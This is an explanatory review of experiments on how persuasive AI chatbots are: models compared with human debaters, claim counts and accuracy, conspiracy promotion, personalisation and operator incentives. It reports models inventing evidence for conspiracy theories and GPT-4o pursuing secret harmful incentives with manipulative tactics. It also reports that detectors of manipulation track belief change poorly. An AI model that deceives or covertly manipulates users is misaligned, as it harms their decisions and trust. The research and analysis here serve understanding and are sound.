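In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or a model. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The six persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to rely on facts and evidence. The table gives each human group's effect relative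 to the neutral chat, and how much larger the models' effect was, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
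| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues, and the best performers in most groups won up to £1,000. During coaching they could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written instead. Measured against the models in the same experiment, the gap was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. The 4.6-point gap compares debaters with the models' average over three experiments, so the half-point difference between 4.6 and 4.1 understates how much the gap shrank. The debaters themselves improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

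The models averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments, while the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, participants gave an average of 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3p more after talking to the model. The model therefore increased donations by over three times as much as the canvassers did, though the ratio between total donations was smaller because the totals include what people would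 have given anyway.

The format suited the models. The humans could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed them down. The canvassers also had to persuade strangers in writing. People may do better in person, or with someone who already trusts them, so we can't tell from these experiments how a model would compare with Dana's sister.

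### What makes one model more persuasive than another

An earlier set of experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), varied the models themselves. It covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A chat with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its sample was smaller.

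The researchers then compared four ways to make a model more persuasive: increasing its size, training it differently, changing its instructions, and giving it information about the user.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) in place of an older one (August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
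| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

These gains come on top of effects of roughly 7 to 11 points. Scale also helped, but reliably only among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. The trend disappeared among commercial models, probably because each company trains its models differently after the initial stage. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be about the same size, but they differed by more than the 3.2 points that the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

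The third and fourth rows cover extra training for persuasion. The researchers used over 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. So restricting access to the biggest models would not be enough to keep persuasive AI away from people with little money. Training open models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference to their persuasiveness.

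The researchers also tried eight instructions based on theories of persuasion. The one that asked for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Two did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these methods may work better for humans, because people more readily believe that a human's sympathy is real. Giving the model information about the user never added more than a point, whichever way the researchers supplied it.

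Combining the most effective choices gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start.

### More claims, and less arguing back

The successful methods all increased the number of checkable factual claims in the conversation, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the set-ups tested in 2025 and 75% among commercial models.

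In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting the models' speed and message length. Elite debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the models were held to about 55 words and 92 seconds per message, their 4.1-point lead over coached debaters fell to zero (margin of error about ±1.7 points). They also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated the limited models' arguments as weaker and said they learned less from them. These ratings fell by almost twice as much as ratings of how well the models understood the participants.

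Across 13 groups of humans and models, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they detected no difference between human and machine persuaders. They can't tell why claims work. Each one may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The content of the claims would matter much only in the first two cases.

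The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made between four and five. They were still as persuasive as the slowed models, which made 12. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or used them at better moments.

*From People to Prompts*, Tomaino's (2026) account of his own experiments, suggests a second mechanism. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who argued the opposite view. A language model wrote all the partner's replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to a chatbot. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had described AI as having no real opinions or a fixed position,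 so there was little point in trying to convince it.

The two explanations are compatible, and both may have applied in the contest with debaters. Nobody told those participants that they were talking to a machine, but an instant 300-word reply strongly suggests one, and participants found the slowed models more human. Slowing a model may therefore have reduced its effect partly because people had more time, and more inclination, to disagree. An experiment would have to vary speed, length and what people believe about their partner separately to measure how much each contributes.

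### Does the truth have an advantage?

A model that persuades by making many claims may run out of true ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers confirmed that its ratings were reasonable. Overall, 81% of claims were more accurate than not, but the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. The instruction to use facts lowered the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the older one, but about 13 percentage points less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

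False claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, with no persuasive value of their own. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth. They don't seem to be less compelling either, since in the 2026 contest people's sense that their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner told them was false.

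Most of these political questions have respectable arguments on both sides. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, conspiracy theories. In the study, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the model made its case.

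| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

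In every row except the third, the models were allowed to lie, and on average truth had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard version tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, one participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%. Among the newer models, only GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points.

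An instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut GPT-4o's misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and left its effect when refuting conspiracy theories about the same. The misleading effect fell partly because GPT-4o now failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still had only 64% of its effect without the instruction. For Llama, by contrast, permission to lie did not increase persuasion, perhaps because a model can find many true things to say about a tax policy but few in defence of the chemtrails theory.

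The remaining 4.6 points show that checking claims one at a time has limits, because a model can mislead with true statements by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. The instruction also offers no protection if an operator chooses to omit it.

Costello and colleagues found that truth had some advantages that do not show in the averages. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. A second conversation that rebutted the false claims also lowered belief to about six points below where it had started, though participants had this conversation straight away, and many people outside the laboratory would never have one.

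The researchers also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by only about nine points, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of false beliefs.

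### Why hasn't it shown up in the world?

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), studied the question in real elections. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, short chats moved people in the United States, Canada and Poland towards the candidate they liked less. These included Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot before the 2024 American election and Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris one. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) reports that the chats changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and that here too the chatbots persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence. However, people may not vote according to the preferences they state.

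Tadepalli accepts these results but argues that they don't carry over to the real world. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so if they were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, we should see the effects, and he finds no evidence of them. His explanation is that models can out-debate people but can't make them listen.

Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Experimenters pay people to sit through a political conversation, whereas a campaign has to find people who will do it voluntarily. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, gives a second-hand figure of only 73 people out of 8,000 (0.9%) who were willing to talk politics with an AI. If each of the 73 moved by 13 points, the average over all 8,000 would be about 0.12 points.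 The conversation itself has become very cheap, but a campaign must still pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with that cost included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods.

The argument that a chatbot must first win people's attention is strong for a campaign's chatbot but weaker for a general assistant. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to assistants every week, sometimes about politics. If Tom asks his assistant which party's tax plans would suit him, nobody has had to win his attention. A slant in a widely used assistant's answers could therefore reach far more people than any campaign could persuade to talk to its chatbot.

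Competition may also reduce the effect, because voters in an election hear from several sides, and if each side has an equally persuasive model, much of the influence may cancel out. People in the experiments usually heard only one side. Costello and colleagues' corrections show that a reply can undo much of a model's influence. But competition helps only if people hear both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that when everyone uses the same few models, the companies that supply them gain influence by deciding which positions a model will argue for.

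Persuasion also fades over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 contest, the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

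The 1.9 points that remained suggest that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for months. The decay matters less if the conversation takes place the week before a vote. It might also matter less for someone who talks to an assistant every day, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations maintain the effect, add to it or become less persuasive.

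Even if models were influencing people now, it would be hard to detect. Campaigns and covert operations reportedly use AI to talk with voters, but they have little reason to publish the results, and no one can rerun an election without those conversations. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would not reveal a half-point shift that could decide a close election. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks that models probably don't yet outdo professionals outside the lab, but that this is surprisingly difficult to know. He defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention and building relationships over time, and a 14-minute chat between strangers hardly tests either.

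Tadepalli's flat "no" is therefore too strong. If models were shifting whole electorates by ten points, someone would almost certainly have noticed. But smaller effects, or large effects on the few people who talk to a model at length, could easily have gone unnoticed.

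## Does tailoring a message to the person make it more persuasive?

In large political experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model information about the user made it only 0.4 points more persuasive. Other researchers report much bigger gains, partly because they compare tailored messages with different alternatives.

Suppose a chatbot persuades Tom to open an investment account by playing on his worry that his friends are getting richer. To find out whether the tailoring mattered, a researcher needs to know how well the same chatbot would have done with a good argument written for a general audience. A comparison with a human adviser would mix the effect of tailoring with the effect of using an AI. If the researcher instead used a message written for someone quite unlike Tom, tailoring would look effective even if the tailored message worked no better than the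 general one, because the comparison message would suit him badly.

### Messages matched to personality

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments with 1,788 people. They asked ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 for advertisements and political appeals aimed at people with particular traits. The prompts were as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Most of the traits came from the Big Five, a standard description of personality in terms of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

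In the first of seven experiments by Matz and colleagues, 120 people compared an iPhone advertisement aimed at extraverts with one aimed at introverts and said which was more effective. The more extraverted they were, the more they favoured the extraverts' version. The same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Of the 33 effects tested across the seven experiments, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

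They describe this as an advantage over "non-personalized messages", but in six of the seven experiments the comparison message was written for a different kind of person. They acknowledge that this comparison can't show whether a good match helps or a bad match hurts.

Only the last experiment compared tailored advertisements with generic ones. It involved 297 people whose personalities the researchers had measured six to nine months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements to suit each person's most pronounced trait. Counting only the first advertisement each person saw, the tailored version for a weekend in Rome scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than the generic one, and people said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For a pair of Nike trainers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, which could both have been due to chance. When the same people rated both Rome advertisements,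 they said they would pay $58 more with the tailored one, but nobody in the experiment made an actual purchase.

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, also got uneven results. They showed 400 Americans one-line advertisements for an invented phone, aimed at people high in either openness or neuroticism. Very open people rated GPT-3.5's openness version 4.14 out of 5, and everyone else rated it 3.71. The neuroticism version did no better with neurotic people than with others (3.84 against 4.00). Even the openness result is weak evidence for tailoring, because it compares different people reading the same advertisement. People who are open to new experiences may be more interested in new phones.

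In a second experiment with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues found that 59.1% preferred an AI-made advertisement to a human-made one. The experiment involved no personalisation, so this preference reflects the quality of the AI's advertisements and can't show whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive.

### Political messages, matched and mismatched

For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, including age, occupation, religion and party. A control group read nothing. Everyone else read a 200-word argument by GPT-4 for one of four political positions. Some arguments were written for a general reader, some were tailored to the reader's own attributes and some were tailored to incorrect attributes. Most of the personality experiments lack this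 comparison. The table gives the increase in support over the control group, in percentage points.

| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

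On average, the tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than the generic ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They did clearly worse on China and NATO. Messages tailored to nine attributes were about as persuasive as messages tailored to one.

The NATO results illustrate the problem with comparing only matched and mismatched messages. The generic message beat both the matched message, at 5.6 points, and the mismatched one, at 1.0. If Hackenburg and Margetts had left it out, tailoring would have looked very powerful. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of charity appeals, reports a similar pattern. Messages tailored to the wrong characteristics consistently raised the least money, while correctly tailored ones beat generic ones in only one of two experiments.

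Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality experiments, objected in a letter that GPT-4 had barely tailored the political messages, and that simple demographics are a weaker basis for tailoring than psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the first point. Readers of a correctly tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say that it would appeal to someone somewhat like themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts rejected the second point because party, age and race strongly shape political views and are also what campaigns have on file. They agreed that tailoring might still have an advantage with other models or methods.

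### How much of the 81% is tailoring?

The most quoted figure in favour of personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans argued randomly assigned sides of questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debate took about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

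Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows the odds of greater agreement with the opponent, relative to a debate against a human who had no profile.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

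The 81.2% is therefore the combined effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 a profile. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the profile. Dividing their odds ratios (1.812/1.219) gives about 1.49, so the profile raised the odds by roughly 49%. That comparison uses 300 debates and has a P-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the true effect could be much smaller.

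Salvi and colleagues also report that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. This is the same result in another form, since 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

Later writers have treated the two effects as one. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalisation "a decisive factor" and cites the 81.2% to confirm the size of its effect, although it correctly says that the comparison is with a human.

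It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the profiles. Its arguments scored about the same on measures of style with and without them, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profile changed which issues GPT-4 raised. The humans who received a profile had no extra time to read it, which may be why it didn't help them.

### Style against circumstances

In June 2026, ChatGPT gained a personal finance feature that lets people connect their accounts and save "financial memories". According to Rahman, Cowan and Desai, OpenAI illustrated it with two answers about saving money. Both recommended cutting spending and automating savings, but one used the person's salary and location to present the advice. Their paper *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested whether presenting advice this way affects decisions. Earlier studies had often combined several kinds of tailoring. One study of everyday advice, for example,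 treated demographics, values and personality as a single factor.

The participants were 240 Americans who had invested in shares before. Each person ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes and then ranked them again. The companies were real but were identified only as A, B and C, with market data and arguments for and against each one. There was no correct ranking, and all six possible orders appeared among the first rankings.

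The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had set in advance, regardless of what the person had chosen, and presented it as its own judgement. It followed the same six steps with everyone. For instance, it conceded a strength of its second choice before defending its first. The researchers then switched two kinds of tailoring on or off independently, with 60 people in each of the four combinations:

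- Style matching adapted the length, tone, punctuation and hedging of replies to the person's personality. Very extraverted people got exclamation marks and emojis.
- Tailoring to circumstances gave the model the person's age group, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, income, household and values. It had to connect every reply to at least one fact about the person's life.

If Dana had taken part, the AI might have told her that someone worried about redundancy needs a company with steady earnings. If it had been defending a different ranking, it might have told her that someone with years of work ahead has time to wait for a promising drug.

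To measure movement, the researchers added up how many places each company was from its position in the AI's ranking. If Dana chose B, A, C and the AI argued for A, B, C, then A and B were each one place out, so the distance was 2. Adopting the AI's order would count as a movement of 2. The largest possible movement was 4.

| Outcome | Style not matched | Style matched | No circumstances | Circumstances used |
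|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Shift in likelihood of investing, towards the AI's ranking (−200 to 200) | 29.2 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Judged the AI's ranking to be right (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Tailoring the message to a person's circumstances raised the share of people who changed their ranking by 24 percentage points. It also doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38), and the average movement increased by half a point.

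Style matching had no reliable effect. More people changed their ranking when the style matched, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and on average they ended up no closer to the AI's ranking.

People noticed that the messages were tailored to their circumstances and felt more influenced by them. But Rahman and colleagues detected no change in their ratings of the AI's answers, correctness, intelligence, likeability or trustworthiness, or in whether they would use it again. A company that monitored only satisfaction and trust would have missed the effect on decisions.

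The researchers assigned the AI a ranking to defend without regard to the person, so the facts of someone's life could not, on average, have favoured that ranking. The AI used those facts to support it anyway. Its advice therefore sounded more relevant but suited the person no better, which makes this influence harder to justify than ordinary tailored advice.

The effect on rankings did not extend to how likely people said they were to invest (third row of the table). Someone can swap the ranking of two companies that seem almost equally good without wanting to invest differently. The participants also had no money at stake.

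Even without either kind of tailoring, 26.7% of people changed their ranking. This can't all be credited to the AI, because the experiment had no group that ranked the companies twice without talking to it.

People who started further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, even though they were less inclined to think it was right. They had further to go, and the fraction of the distance that people moved did not depend on where they started.

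Rahman and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis of expertise, comparing 152 people who called themselves beginner or intermediate investors with 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. The less experienced group felt more influenced by the AI (5.14 against 4.29 out of 7), and their confidence in their rankings rose more (8.8 points out of 100 against 4.0). They also changed their rankings more often (52% against 39%), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction. The analysis found no reliable evidence that tailoring itself worked better on them. At most, the result suggests that people who know less about a subject are easier for an AI to influence, whether or not its messages are tailored.

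### Adapting to heart rate and pupils

A user profile stays the same during a conversation, but a headset or watch can measure how someone's body reacts to each argument. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 people recruited through a university. Each person wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals.

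Before the researchers told participants about the sensing, participants rated the adaptive chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 and the ordinary one's at 2.33. Across all conversations, including those after the disclosure, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing than without, on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

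The experiment doesn't show that the model inferred anyone's emotions correctly. When the researchers switched off the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it, so the instructions alone might have produced some of the effect. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions (about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% of the ordinary chatbot's), and it may have been more persuasive because it made its case more directly. A better test would keep the instructions but give the model another person's heartbeat data.

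### Why the results disagree

The findings of Matz and colleagues and of Hackenburg and Margetts conflict largely because the studies used different comparisons and measured different outcomes. In the political data, correctly tailored messages did 1.7 points better than mismatched ones but 1.4 points worse than generic ones. Matz and colleagues mostly compared tailored messages with mismatched ones, and mostly asked people how persuasive a message seemed. In a stricter experiment, 320 people each saw one version of an advertisement and one version of a political speech. Matching still improved their ratings, but had no detectable effect on how much they would pay or donate. Wei and colleagues likewise found a bigger difference in how persuasive the chatbot seemed than in people's opinions.

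Politics may be a harder subject for tailoring than personal decisions, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Salvi and colleagues found an advantage on social and political questions. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that people rated real political advertisements from Facebook as more persuasive when the language suited their level of openness. Again, these ratings don't show that anyone changed their mind.

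A more plausible explanation is that tailoring works better when the personal facts are relevant to the decision. Dana's insecure job is a reason to prefer a steady investment, but it has little to do with NATO. This would also fit the difference between Rome and the trainers, since a weekend away can offer museums to one person and nightclubs to another, while trainers offer everyone much the same thing. People may also be easier to persuade when they have no settled view. Rahman and colleagues' participants had only just read about the three companies, whereas many Americans already have an opinion on NATO.

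The instructions to the models also differed. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to mention the reader's details, and readers hardly noticed the tailoring. Rahman and colleagues required GPT-5.4 to name a fact about the person in every reply. Mentioning someone's job and household may hold their attention, whatever the argument. Because Rahman and colleagues combined circumstances with values, their experiment can't show which of these mattered, or whether naming personal facts was enough by itself.

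Their experiment also supports only limited conclusions about style, because its style matching was weaker than its use of people's circumstances. On a seven-point scale, style matching raised people's sense that the AI communicated like them from 4.72 to 5.23, while using their circumstances raised their sense of personal tailoring from 3.39 to 5.57. A more noticeable change of style might have had more effect, or style matching might take longer than ten minutes to work.

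Hackenburg and Margetts expected tailoring to help more in conversation than in a single message, because a model can respond to what the person says. The results from Salvi and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues fit that idea, but the 0.4-point gain from 2025 also came from conversations, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for political messages customised to the reader. Conversation alone doesn't seem to make tailoring effective.

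The strength of the generic message probably matters more. If a model has 200 words and uses some of them on an argument tailored to a retired Baptist in Ohio, it may have to leave out a better argument that works on almost everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive case may depend on the issue rather than the audience, and that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes of the groups it was addressing. Rahman and colleagues avoided this trade-off by keeping the evidence and the order of the argument the same. A judge model that wasn't told which group each transcript came from confirmed that the AI covered about the same amount of evidence with and without tailoring. Tailoring may therefore help only when it adds to a strong argument rather than replacing it, though no experiment here tested this directly.

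Sample size explains some of the remaining disagreement. Hackenburg and Margetts estimate that tailored messages were 1.4 points less persuasive than generic ones, and their P-value implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points. Their experiment could have missed a half-point advantage for tailoring, but a three-point advantage would be hard to reconcile with their result. The experiments by Salvi and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues are much smaller. A small experiment usually reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so its significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect.

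On this evidence, tailoring doesn't reliably make a model more persuasive, and in politics a good generic argument usually does about as well. The strongest evidence that tailoring can help comes from an experiment on a personal decision, in which the model explicitly used people's circumstances. That experiment found a 24-point increase, but another group should repeat it before anyone treats that figure as typical.

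### Months of memory

None of these experiments tested an assistant that had gathered information about its user over months. Participants filled in a questionnaire, or the researchers already had their answers on file, and the persuasion took place in a single session. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies of persuasion by language models don't personalise messages, and calls for tests in sustained dialogues.

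Long-term memory could strengthen tailoring in ways that a questionnaire can't. An assistant might have a record of which arguments Dana has accepted, what she regretted buying and how she writes when she is worried. She might also trust it more after months of useful answers. Style could then matter more than it did in ten minutes with a stranger. But she might also learn to recognise the assistant's habits and discount them.

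Errors in an LLM system's memory of a user could make its tailored messages less persuasive. In the political experiment, messages based on the wrong attributes had about half the effect of generic ones. Stored facts also go out of date at different rates. When Matz and colleagues measured people's personalities again after six to nine months, the new scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.88, but a salary or a relationship can change in a day.

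The most direct test would be to randomly switch memory on or off for consenting users of a real assistant and follow their decisions for several months. The generic answers given without memory would need to be as good as the personalised ones, because removing memory might also make answers worse. Researchers would also have to record what users did with their money or how they voted, since the experiment with the three companies suggests that their opinion of the assistant might not change.

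## What happens when the operator's interests differ from the user's?

Rahman and colleagues chose which ranking of drug companies their AI would defend, and facts about people's lives made its arguments more effective. In a commercial product, the operator (the company that runs it) can choose what the AI argues for. The operator usually benefits from giving Dana good advice, because she'll stop using an assistant that costs her money. But it may earn more if she buys an expensive policy, chats for longer or gives a thumbs-up to a reply she later regrets.

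The operator's interest can reach her in several ways, and most of them don't require anyone to want manipulation.

| Route | How it works | Does anyone have to intend manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The operator's written instructions direct the model towards an outcome | Someone intends the outcome, but not necessarily the tactics |
| Paid placement | A company pays to appear beside an answer or inside it | No: the company wants a sale, and software may learn which moments produce one |
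| Training on ratings or engagement | Training rewards whatever earns approval or keeps people chatting | No |
| Favouring the operator's own products | The model describes its maker's products more kindly than rivals' | No: training text alone could cause it |

### A hidden incentive in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) reports a study called PUPPET, which recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

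GPT-4o had a harmful incentive, a prosocial one or none. It also received either a profile of the person or instructions to keep its advice generic, which made six groups. On money questions, the harmful incentive was to encourage unnecessary spending and the prosocial one was to point out cheaper options. Other harmful incentives were to make people depend emotionally on AI, overwork, share more data or adopt the designer's worldview. In the four groups with an incentive, the model had to keep it secret. At each turn it received three randomly drawn tactics, such as guilt or an appeal to authority, and could use one or none. Even the prosocial groups therefore involved a risk of process harm.

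People's ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points and a median near zero, so people differed widely and movements in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The 15.7-point average covers all six groups, including those with a neutral assistant, so it doesn't measure the effect of a hidden incentive. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief are a better indication of that effect, and they were twice as high for people whose assistant had a harmful incentive (odds ratio 2.01). For example, doubling the odds would raise a 30% chance to 46%. A smaller repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people produced almost the same average movement.

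PUPPET included the groups needed to test whether a profile makes a harmful incentive more effective, but Shen and colleagues do not report this comparison for belief shifts. They do show that the model used the profiles. In a sample of 17 conversations, human raters scored the personalised ones 3.83 out of 5 for personalisation and the generic ones 2.00.

They also tried four existing detection methods, in which a language model reads a transcript and looks for features such as manipulative tactics or dishonesty. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a weak correlation of 0.14. A balanced chat can change someone's mind a great deal and a guilt trip can fail, so the detectors may still be useful for finding manipulation, but counting tactics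 doesn't measure how much people's beliefs change.

Asking models to predict each person's new rating worked somewhat better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's profile made little difference to most models. GPT-4o's predictions were still off by an average of 14.3 points, compared with 15.7 for predicting that nobody's rating would change.

### Choosing the worse option

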